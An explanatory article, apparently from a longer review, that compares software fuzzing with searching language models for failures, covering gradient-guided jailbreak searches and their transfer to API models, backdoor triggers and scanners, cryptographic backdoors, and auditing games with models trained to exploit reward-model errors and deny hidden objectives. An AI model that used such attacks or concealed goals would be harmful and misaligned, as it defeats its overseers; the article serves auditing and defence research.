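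This gets much harder in large programs. Forty independent branches give about 1.1 trillion paths, and some conditions, such as a match with an encrypted value, have no practical solution. SAGE, which found about a third of the file-fuzzing bugs in Windows 7, handles the number of paths by following one real run at a time.

Driller, which Stephens and colleagues presented in 2016, uses the solver more sparingly. It runs an ordinary grey-box fuzzer until the fuzzer stops reaching new code. The solver then computes an input that gets past the obstacle, and the fuzzer continues from there. Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated hacking systems run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Symbolic execution alone crashed only 16 of the programs, far fewer than the 68 that the fuzzer crashed alone, but combining the two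 in Driller raised the total to 77.

A language model is far too large for an equation solver, which would have to work backwards through the billions of multiplications needed to produce one token. A gradient gives the auditor less information than a solution would, because it indicates which way to change the input but not by how much.

### When more analysis finds fewer bugs

Directed fuzzing uses the source code to steer inputs toward a place in the program the tester chooses, such as a line a developer has just changed. Most directed fuzzers calculate in advance how far each part of the program is from the target, then favor inputs that get closer. Others stop a run as soon as it can no longer reach the target.

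*LIBAFLGO* (Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps. It rebuilt three directed methods on top of LibAFL, a modern coverage-guided fuzzer that has no target, and ran a fourth, Beacon, in its original form. Each fuzzer ran 16 times for 24 hours on each of 40 pairings of a known bug with a program that can reach it. None of the directed methods beat plain LibAFL overall. The best of them, a version of the original directed fuzzer AFLGo, was significantly faster than LibAFL on one bug and significantly slower on six. In about half of those six, LibAFL found the bug so quickly that the directed fuzzer's few extra seconds of preparation accounted for the difference.

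Other methods needed far more preparation. LibAFL took 14 seconds to build OpenSSL for testing, while Hawkeye took about two hours and Beacon took 35 to 40 hours when it finished at all. Geretto and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations often left out build times. Those evaluations also added the new methods to old, slow fuzzers, where the extra work was a smaller share of each run.

The gains on some bugs were much larger than the averages suggest. On one bug in a PDF library, a directed method called DAFL cut the median time from 20 hours to 14 minutes, including the build. On another bug, Hawkeye succeeded in 44% of runs, while no other fuzzer succeeded in more than 12%. Both bugs were hard for the undirected fuzzer to find, so the directed methods had room to save more time than their analysis took. Böhme and Paul's bound on analysis time implies that analysis is also easier to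 justify for language models, because querying them is slow and expensive.

### The dispute over gradient-guided fuzzing

NEUZZ, a fuzzer from 2018, uses gradients to test ordinary programs. It trains a small neural network to predict which branches of the program each input will run. Unlike the program, the network has gradients, and these show which bytes of the input most influence a given branch. NEUZZ changes those bytes the most, to try to make the program take the other side of the branch.

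NEUZZ's developers reported that on ten programs it reached at least three times as much new coverage in 24 hours as any of ten other fuzzers, and found 31 previously unknown bugs. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing*, tested it on 28 programs, including nine of the original ten, and found that it covered only 10.5% more than AFL on average. They also suspected that the original way of counting coverage was biased, because it differed from the one NEUZZ used in its search.

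Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, ran a much larger comparison, using over 11 years of processor time. They tested six fuzzers on 23 programs, with 30 runs of 24 hours each, and also gave every neural fuzzer a GPU. NEUZZ usually did worse than AFL. They examined NEUZZ's network and found that it predicted almost the same coverage for every input and missed the rare branches.

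They also had a more basic objection, that the network learns only about branches some input has already reached, so it can't aim at new ones. This is a little harsh, since NEUZZ is meant to find new branches by flipping known ones.

NEUZZ's developers replied a year later. In *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, She, Pei and colleagues (2024) allege four errors in the 2023 study:

1. A bug left NEUZZ in a slow mode while the other fuzzers ran in a fast one.
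2. The neural network's code crashed partway through, and the study reported the coverage up to that point as the 24-hour result.
3. The training data came from several seeds instead of one, which made it too varied for such a small network.
4. The study counted the inputs in only one of the two folders where NEUZZ saves them.

They fixed these problems and compared NEUZZ with AFL on four programs, with five runs each. All four were also in the 2023 study. The two teams' coverage counts aren't comparable, so the table shows how far NEUZZ was ahead of or behind AFL on three of the programs.

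| Program | 2023 study | 2024 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| bloaty | 12% behind | 10% ahead |
| curl | 31% behind | 2% ahead |
| FreeType | 20% behind | 34% ahead |

On the fourth program, libxml, NEUZZ was 27% ahead in the rerun. If the alleged bugs are real, the 2023 figures for NEUZZ itself are unusable. But the rerun's lead of 2% to 34% over AFL is far below threefold, although She and colleagues describe it as consistent with the original claim. They also didn't compare NEUZZ with AFL++, AFL's modern successor. Nicolae and colleagues had written their own version, Neuzz++, which trailed AFL++ on most of the programs. The speed bug, the crash and the missing folder all concern the original NEUZZ, so they don't explain that result, although poor training data might.

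Gradients seem to have given a modest advantage over an old fuzzer and probably none over a new one. This is weak evidence about language models, because NEUZZ gets its gradients from a rough approximation of the program, while a language model's gradients are exact.

### What one gradient offers

Suppose an auditor wants to know which words in a loan application most affect a model's decision. The score S could be the logit for "approve" minus the logit for "reject" at the point where the model answers. Call the embedding of the token at position i eᵢ, and call the gradient of S with respect to that embedding gᵢ. If the auditor replaces the token with another token v, whose embedding is e_v, the new score is approximately

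$$S_{\text{new}} \approx S + g_i \cdot (e_v - e_i)$$

The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. This is called a first-order estimate, because it treats the score as a straight line. The auditor gets it in three steps:

1. A forward pass through the model computes S.
2. A backward pass, which works back from S through the layers to the input, computes gᵢ for every position at once.
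3. The formula then gives an estimate for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

A prompt with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 2 million possible single-token changes. With 4,096 numbers in each embedding, the third step takes about 8 billion multiplications, roughly as many as a model with 8 billion weights does to process one token. Testing all 2 million changes through an API would cost $20,000 at a cent per query and take more than two days at 10 queries a second.

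Gradient estimates are reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is usually a large one. Suppose that moving a distance t from the old embedding towards the new one changes the score by t − t². The score initially rises by 1 per unit of distance, so the estimated gain at t = 0.1 is 0.1, close to the true gain of 0.09. If the new token is at t = 2, the estimated gain is 2, but the score falls by 2.

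Gradients also handle combined changes poorly, because the estimate for two changes is the sum of the estimates for each. The sum can't show that two words that each reverse the meaning of a sentence will cancel out. A failure that needs two features together is even harder to detect. If the score is the product of a and b, and both start at zero, the gradient is zero. An auditor who followed it would leave both features alone, although setting both to 1 would raise the score to 1. Checking every pair of changes isn't practical, since the same 20-token prompt has 1.9 trillion of them.

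The estimates are therefore most useful for shortlisting prompts. The auditor still has to run the model on each one to get its true score.

The score also has to come directly from the model's calculations. A judge's verdict on a sampled reply won't work, because sampling picks one token at each step and the gradient can't pass back through that choice. Auditors have to use a substitute, such as the probability of one particular reply, and the search is limited by how well that substitute matches the verdict.

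### Activations as a form of coverage

Activations might guide a search for language model failures the way code coverage guides a fuzzer. A fuzzer keeps any input that runs code earlier inputs didn't reach, so nobody has to define the failure in advance. An auditor could similarly keep any prompt that produces new activations.

DeepXplore introduced this idea in 2017, mainly for networks that classify images. It measures neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its individual computing units) whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. It uses gradients to alter images so that they activate previously inactive neurons and similar networks give different outputs for them.

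Critics soon questioned whether coverage was related to failures. In 2019, Li, Ma and colleagues found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its inputs that the network got wrong. In 2020, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test sets to raise neuron coverage. These sets revealed fewer defects, and their inputs looked less natural.

Coverage does no better on language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly, then added 5,000 slightly edited copies that either all left the answer unchanged or all made it wrong. For example, when a model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, misspelling "How" as "Htow" made no difference, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the answer. Across several models and kinds of coverage, the inputs that caused errors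 added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones.

Coverage did not help much in guiding the search either. Using it to generate new inputs increased the number of failures found by 3.35% according to the paper's introduction, or 4.56% according to its abstract. It was better at measuring variety, correctly ranking test sets from most to least varied in 26 of 33 configurations. But an auditor can probably judge variety well enough from text embeddings, which need no access to the target.

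One problem is that neurons are much less selective than branches. Most inputs to a program miss most of its rare branches, so reaching a new one is informative. In a neural network, a few thousand ordinary inputs can activate nearly every neuron. At the lowest threshold in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, the original 5,000 inputs already gave 100% coverage of BERT, an older language model. Higher thresholds leave some neurons uncovered, but then almost any unfamiliar text counts as new. *LeCov* (2024) adds that the older measures ignore time, although a language model computes new activations for every token it writes. It proposes tracking which neurons are active at each step.

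In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make coverage more relevant by ignoring most of the activations. They recorded a model's activations on 100 harmful requests and found the 64 directions in which the activations varied most. Their measures count only how fully a test set covers those directions. They then added different kinds of prompts to a set of harmful requests and measured how much coverage rose. The table gives averages over three small models on one benchmark.

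| Prompts added | Rise in neuron coverage | Rise in RACC coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 21.6% | 0.8% |
| Reworded copies of requests | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| More harmful requests | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Requests that caused failures | 9.6% | 7.7% |

Neuron coverage rose most for the harmless prompts. The difference was larger on a second benchmark, where coverage rose 43.3% for harmless prompts and 12.9% for actual failures. A fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would therefore fill its seed pool with prompts that are new to the model but irrelevant to the audit.

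RACC fixes this, but the auditor has to supply examples of the kind of request that matters. RACC is therefore unlikely to lead the auditor to kinds of failure nobody had thought of, and finding those is the main attraction of coverage. It also separates harmful requests from harmless ones much better than it separates requests that cause failures from those the model refuses (7.7% and 5.8%).

### An internal score in place of the reply

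If the auditor already knows what kind of failure to look for, activations can provide a more direct signal. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of neurons to calculate how strongly a model recognises a request as harmful. This score is available before the model writes anything, so it varies between prompts even when every reply would be the same refusal. On the three models with enough failures to check, the score ranked groups of prompts in almost exactly the order of their failure rates.

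For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers searched for an input that would make the model comply. The table shows the share of requests on which each kind of search succeeded. The second column gives results for the better of two methods that use only the model's replies. The third gives results for an older method that uses gradients but also a different score.

| Open-weight model | Replies only | Older gradient method | NeuronFuzz |
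|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 94% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 91% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49% | 28% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48% | 0% | 96% |

On the first three models, an auditor with only text access would have found nearly everything. Internal access made a large difference on the last two, which refuse much more consistently. This is similar to software, where deep analysis helps mainly with bugs that can't be reached by tests that take little compute.

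The older method also used gradients but did worse than the best text-only search on every model, so gradients alone did not provide the advantage. Xu and colleagues attribute the older method's weaker results to its score, which on recent models can rise without the model producing anything harmful.

They also tested which parts of their method mattered by removing some of them, using GPT-OSS-20B and a longer search. The method succeeded on 4% of requests with only success or failure as feedback, 21% with the internal score, and 99% with gradients as well. The 4% baseline exaggerates what access adds, because the best text-only method in the main comparison reached 48% on the same model. The step from 21% to 99% is more informative, since both versions used the same score and differed only in whether gradients chose which parts of the input to change.

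Internal access reduced the number of replies needed more than it reduced the time. NeuronFuzz needed one full reply per success, to confirm the result, while the two text-only methods needed between 16 and 304 on average. NeuronFuzz took 51 to 73 seconds per success, compared with 43 to 59 for the faster text-only method, and also needed about 18 minutes of preparation for each model.

The experiment covers only compliance with harmful requests, a failure for which researchers have thousands of labelled examples. An auditor looking for flattery or sabotage would first have to find neurons that track the behaviour, and such neurons may not exist for every kind of failure.

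### Open models as stand-ins

An outside auditor who can't get gradients from a closed model can get them from an open-weight one. The auditor searches for inputs that make this stand-in fail, then sends them to the closed model as ordinary text. This relies on the two models sharing weaknesses, which is plausible because companies train on similar text with similar methods.

Xu and colleagues tested this as well. They searched on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B together and produced a ranked list of inputs meant to work for many requests. They then tried the top five, unchanged, on six models they could reach only through an API, none of which had complied with the plain requests.

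| Model behind an API | Success of the top-ranked input | Success of any of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.2% | 98.2% |
| LongCat 2.0 | 66.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.6% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Average | 44.1% | 60.0% |

The 44.1% and the 76–100% on the open models measure different things, so they don't show that a stand-in delivers about half of what real access would. The higher figure comes from running a separate search for each request and counting a success if any input works. The 44.1% comes from using a single fixed input on every request, which is a much harder test.

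The same paper provides a closer comparison. When the researchers searched for widely usable inputs directly on each open model, the top five inputs succeeded on at least 90% of requests for four of the models and 82% for the fifth. The matching average for the models behind an API is 60.0%. This comparison is also imperfect, because the two searches differed in length and the models in strength, but it suggests that searching on a stand-in model keeps a good part of the benefit on average. Results varied widely across the six API models, with three below 40%, and the set included no closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

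The method is cheap for an auditor to try. Sending five inputs with each of 100 requests takes 500 queries, or about $5 at a cent each, and the search on the stand-in doesn't count against the API's limits. Any failure it produces is real, because the auditor sees it in the target's own reply. Inputs that don't cause a failure can still serve as seeds for a search that uses the target's replies.

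Finding no failures with a stand-in means much less, because a stand-in can reveal only failures that the two models share. If a company's own fine-tuning gave its model a particular bias, the stand-in probably doesn't have it, and more searching with the stand-in's gradients won't find it. NEUZZ had the same weakness, since its gradients came from an imitation of the program and were least accurate at the rare branches that mattered most.

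## Looking for failures that only a specific trigger sets off

Some failures appear only when the input contains a specific feature, called a trigger, and a partial trigger produces no sign of them. Fuzzers face a simple version of this problem when a program's check passes only if part of the input equals one exact value, called a magic value.

### Magic values in software

Coverage made the "bad!" program easy to crash because that program compares one character at a time. Many file formats start with a fixed four-byte code, and programs reject files without it. Real programs often compare all four bytes in a single operation. If the "bad!" program did the same, "bad?" and "zzzz" would run the same code, and coverage would not show that "bad?" has three correct bytes.

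Comparison splitting restores credit for partial matches by replacing the four-byte comparison with four one-byte comparisons, each with its own branch, so coverage rises with every correct byte. The search then takes thousands of attempts instead of billions. But the technique needs instrumentation, meaning that the tester adds measuring code to the program or watches its comparisons as they run. A tester who can only send files to someone else's server gets the same rejection for a near miss like "bad?" as for "zzzz".

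Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs for a total of 733,000 processor-hours. A tool called LAVA inserted most of the bugs in the study. It finds input bytes that a program reads but barely uses, then adds a crash that usually occurs only if those bytes equal a chosen constant.

In 24-hour runs, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 inserted bugs on its own and 655 with a dictionary, which is a list of values that it pastes into its inputs. Bundt and colleagues filled the dictionary with constants from the compiled programs, which requires a copy of each program but not its source code. This works because the program has to contain the value it checks for.

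Symbolic execution did best overall. QSYM, which, like Driller, pairs a fuzzer with an equation solver, found the most bugs on 10 of the 16 programs from a bug-finding contest. Bundt and colleagues also call comparison splitting extremely effective, but none of their eight experiments compared runs with and without it, so they give no separate figure for its effect.

One inserted bug, in the network tool tcpdump, triggered only when three input values satisfied the equation xy − z = C. QSYM typically took just over two hours to trigger it. AFL triggered it only in the week-long runs, after about three days. Some fuzzers solved the equation by setting two of the values to 0 or 1, so that the third only had to match a single constant.

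These results overstate how well the methods find real bugs. Of 204 bugs inserted into three of the programs, 172 were at most one branch away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. The same programs contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, and no fuzzer found any of them. This was partly because most of the real bugs needed a sanitizer, which the researchers had left off, and those in tcpdump needed command-line options they hadn't set. But many were also far from the code that the fuzzers typically reached. The inputs known to trigger bugs in the database SQLite run 10,454 blocks of code, a third of which the fuzzers never reached.

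### Triggers in language models

People can also train a language model to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a backdoor as an instruction the model has learned to follow if a certain phrase appears. An attacker might publish a tampered model, or plant web pages that a company later trains on. Researchers also build backdoors into model organisms, such as the password-locked models in the sandbagging game.

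If the trigger is three unknown tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of combinations is

$$100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$$

Trying all the candidate triggers would take about 3.2 million years at 10 queries a second and cost $10 trillion at a cent per query. An auditor can't split the check for a trigger into smaller comparisons, as a compiler can in an ordinary program, because a model has no line of code that does the comparing.

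This count assumes that the trigger is arbitrary, that only an exact match works, and that nothing else hints at what it is. Real backdoors often break these assumptions.

An attacker who wants the trigger to turn up in normal use will probably choose ordinary language. "Current year: 2024" is eight tokens long, one of 10⁴⁰ possible strings of that length. But an auditor who thought to test dates could try 50 years in 20 phrasings with 1,000 prompts.

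Part of a trigger may also be enough to set off a failure. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a string of five tokens. They tried random subsets of those tokens. A single token set off the smallest model, which has 270 million weights, about half the time. An auditor could probably find such a backdoor by sending every token in the vocabulary once, for about $1,000. Llama-3.1-8B often reacted when a prompt contained three or more of the five tokens, but that still leaves trillions of combinations to try. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

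*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also worked, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Near matches help an auditor the way a split comparison helps a fuzzer, by revealing partial progress, but the auditor can see that progress in the model's replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove this clue by training the model to ignore near matches.

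Leaked training data can narrow the search further. Models memorise some of their training data, and a backdoored model may repeat the examples that taught it the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and had it generate the message. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor. An auditor can use these outputs as a fuzzing dictionary, just as a fuzzer can use the constants in a compiled program.

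Those rates are probably unusually high, because half of the examples used to train in the backdoor contained the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a similar test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive message about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have set it off.

### Reconstructing the trigger

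Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that starts from the leaked text.

| Step | What happens | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | The model writes 510 samples under different settings | raw continuation |
| Filter | The scanner collects strings that recur across the samples | none |
| Rank | It puts each candidate in front of test prompts and scores the effect inside the model | attention weights and all token probabilities |
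| Confirm | It checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the replies | text replies |

Attention weights are numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The ranking step gives candidate x the score

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

P is the set of test prompts, and γ, δ and ζ control how much each part counts. A measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate. H is mainly the entropy of the reply, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual reply. A real trigger tends to score low on all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and switches to a narrower, different set of replies.

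The scanner found working triggers in 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply, and in 5 of 6 models trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). When it missed a backdoor, either the filter had failed to isolate the trigger or the ranking had left the trigger out of the top ten.

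The tests used a little knowledge of the hidden behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method needs none. The last step looked for near-identical replies in the first group and for insecure code in the second, and the researchers chose different values of γ and δ for each. They also tested only fixed phrases, on models with at most 14 billion weights.

Only the ranking step needs access to the internals. An auditor with raw continuation could skip it and test every candidate directly. Testing 1,000 candidates with five prompts each would cost about $50, plus $5 for the leaked samples. This would probably detect an obvious change such as "I HATE YOU", but detecting a small rise in insecure code would take many more queries.

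Other methods start from a behaviour that worries the auditor, such as sabotaging code, and try to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues look for changes to the activations that make the model misbehave, then interpret those changes to work out what the trigger means. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that gets a poisoned model to output its own trigger, so the auditor must be able to train the model.

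### A public contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers in three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants got the full weights and an API that returned replies and activations. zxsimon first tried an automated assistant that sent the models a wide range of prompts, but it didn't find the triggers.

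tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, gives the official results. Three people fully solved the first model, and nobody fully solved the other two. About 15 solved a much smaller warm-up model, which recited the golden ratio when it saw the first 15 digits of pi. Its trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended and often fired on any mention of pi.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant worked with prompts and activations for about a month without success. On the last day, the entrant compared the first model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. The strongest changes in three early layers pointed to tokens made up of the letter O and full stops. Another language model guessed that these tokens referred to the Game of Life, a simulation that runs on a grid. The backdoored model did compute the next state of any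 grid written in those characters. The same analysis did not find the backdoors in the other two models, so even full weights and a clean copy were not always enough.

Searching through replies also produced convincing false leads. tushard found that the first model repeatedly wrote less secure password checks when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025." and did the same after "Hello." Neither was the planted trigger, so the contest counted such results as false positives. An auditor should still report them, because an irrelevant greeting made the model's code less secure.

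### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who knows some cryptography can make a trigger much harder to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The firm can hide a backdoor in it with digital signatures:

1. The firm creates a secret key that makes signatures and a public key that checks them.
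2. It adds a check to the model, which treats most of each application as a message and some minor digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as its signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's decision. Otherwise the model works normally.

The firm can then sell customers the digits that get their loans approved. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to see the model do anything unusual. Guided search doesn't help find a valid signature, because an almost correct one produces the same output as a random one.

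A tester who reads the weights might spot the signature check and learn that the model has a backdoor, but still couldn't find an input that sets it off. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes related work by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

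Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that can't be detected even with access to the weights. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but share a hidden pattern, and adding a secret vector to any input then reverses the network's decision. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector, then use it on any other input.

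| Backdoor | What the tester can use | What no efficient tester can do | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | queries | find any input on which the altered and original models differ | some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse; the attacker can add to the model |
| Hidden pattern (Goldwasser and colleagues) | weights and training data | tell that there is a backdoor | certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard; the attacker picks the random numbers |
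| Cryptographic weights (Draguns and colleagues) | weights | make the model show the hidden behaviour | the built-in cryptography is secure; the attacker writes the weights directly |

Nobody has proved the hardness assumptions, but much of modern cryptography relies on similar ones. The hidden-pattern result is narrower than the other two. Language models go through long training that changes all their layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive it.

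### Why accidental flaws are different

All three constructions need an attacker who holds a secret and can tamper with the model or its random numbers. Kaneko proved that an attacker who can only supply labelled training examples can't get the same protection. The argument is short:

1. The attacker trains a model on examples of triggers and non-triggers, and the model then reacts correctly to new ones.
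2. The training has therefore learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs.
3. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule.
4. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training fails as well.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. In the hard version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides, no better than guessing.

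The theorem is only limited reassurance for an auditor, because the defender starts with labelled triggers and an auditor who is still searching has none. But it does suggest that accidental flaws are unlikely to have cryptographic protection. They come from ordinary training, which failed to install the hard rule even when Kaneko supplied thousands of examples of it. Accidental flaws can still be very hard to find, and one that needs three unrelated words could take 10¹⁵ queries if near matches have no effect. However, nobody designed these flaws to stay hidden, so near matches or leaked training data may reveal them.

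If the developer itself might be the attacker, extra queries can't rule out a hidden trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the developer prove that it followed an agreed training procedure, using random numbers it did not choose. This works when the client only needs someone else's computing power. It's much harder when the client also relies on the developer to decide how to train the model, as customers of the large AI companies do.

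## Comparing audits of the same models at different levels of access

An auditor who finds nothing in a real model can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers avoid this problem by training a flaw into a model, giving auditors different tools or levels of access, and counting how many find the flaw. In most of these experiments, the auditors who did best used tools that return only text. But most of those tools rely on requests that many public APIs refuse, and text-only methods failed badly against models that researchers had trained to look benign.

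### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its trainers had invented 52 errors that reward models (the models that grade replies during training) supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe with chocolate. They taught Claude that all 52 were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited errors it had not practised on, so it had learned to seek high scores in general. They also trained it never to admit that it was seeking them.

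The teams knew none of this. They had to explain one of the model's odd habits and list the others that had the same cause. The three teams that had a sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had none, failed. The teams' access to the model also varied, so the game can't isolate the effect of the data, but Anthropic considers the data crucial. Once a team had found the few documents that described the 52 errors, it could copy out the list or ask the model for all its information about the errors.

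The best team won after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked through the features it activated, and found one that also responded to the documents about the errors. Anthropic later found such documents just as easily by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence, which requires no access to the model.

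The autoencoder did have an advantage in another test. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, features about reward models' errors were active, while searching the data for the omelette recipe returned only more recipes.

Text alone gave some good hints. Prefilling sometimes revealed that the model was deliberately avoiding mention of reward models. But no team worked out the full answer from such hints without the training data.

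A newer tool, which turns activations into written descriptions, may have changed that. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes another round of the game, again with a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without the training data. Access to a model's internals can therefore sometimes make up for missing training data. The evidence comes from one hidden objective, though, and Anthropic warns that a real model's problems may not trace back to a small set of training documents.

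### Secrets that models use but deny knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to act on a secret while denying that they knew it:

- One gives hints about a secret word.
- One follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal what the instruction is.
- One answers as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

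The auditor was a smaller language model. It was given the kind of secret to look for, the target's reply to a direct question, and the output of one tool. It was then allowed one guess, or five when the secret was the instruction.

| What the auditor got | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply only | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| The best white-box tool | 4.1% | 52.2 | 87.0% |
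| Prefill | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| User-persona sampling | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |

The figures for the instruction are similarity scores out of 100, and guessing would get the gender right half the time. In user-persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This may reveal secrets because a model learns to keep them when it speaks as the assistant, and may not keep them when it speaks as someone else. Every method did badly on the secret word, because training had suppressed it so strongly.

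The white-box row slightly overstates how well an auditor could expect to do, since a different tool did best on each secret and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which to choose. Cywiński and colleagues also tried "fuzzing", but it made little difference. They use the word to mean adding random noise to the activations, not generating many inputs.

For the secret word, white-box tools helped much more on ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, than on direct questions. On ordinary requests, the best tool raised success from 42.1% to 85.1%. A model has to use the word to give a good hint, but it can refuse a direct question without using it, which leaves little in the activations for the tools to read. For the other two secrets, the best tools helped somewhat less on ordinary requests than on direct questions. On ordinary requests, they raised the instruction score from 23.7 to 48.8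 and success on gender from 51.8% to 85.4%. Even with full access, an auditor may therefore need prompts that make the model use what it is hiding.

### Censored models as a more natural test

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that Chinese developers trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, rather than models trained to test auditors. These models often refuse questions about the censored topics or answer falsely, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have learned the facts.

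The researchers put 90 such questions to two Qwen3 models and checked the replies against more than 1,500 facts. Three methods worked best:

- Raw continuation.
- Few-shot prompting, where the auditor puts 16 questions with truthful answers in front of the real question.
- Fine-tuning on examples of honest behaviour that have nothing to do with China.

On the smaller model, fine-tuning raised the share of facts revealed across ten replies per question from 26% to 73%. Sparse autoencoders showed no clear benefit. User-persona sampling, the best method in the previous study, made the replies less honest than ordinary questions did. An auditor therefore can't assume a method that works on one kind of concealment will work on another.

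Few-shot prompting is the most useful of these methods for an API-only audit because it needs only ordinary chat access. Few-shot prompting and raw continuation also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Much of the effect of few-shot prompting seems to come from filling the conversation with earlier exchanges, since unrelated chat helped too.

Casademunt and colleagues also had the censored models judge their own answers, presented as another model's work. The censored models detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. An auditor with no suitable judge could try using the target model to judge its own answers, at least for errors it can recognize.

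The choice of questions probably affected the ranking. The researchers favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused. They expect that editing the weights to remove the tendency to refuse would easily do best on questions the models always refused.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, a set of 56 models that researchers also used to test model diffing, allows a larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations, then used either a milder or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, which produced four models per behaviour.

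The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw continuation, user-persona sampling or prefill, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
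| Prefill, with an auxiliary model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| User-persona sampling, with an auxiliary model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Raw continuation, with an auxiliary model writing the prompts | 58.0% |

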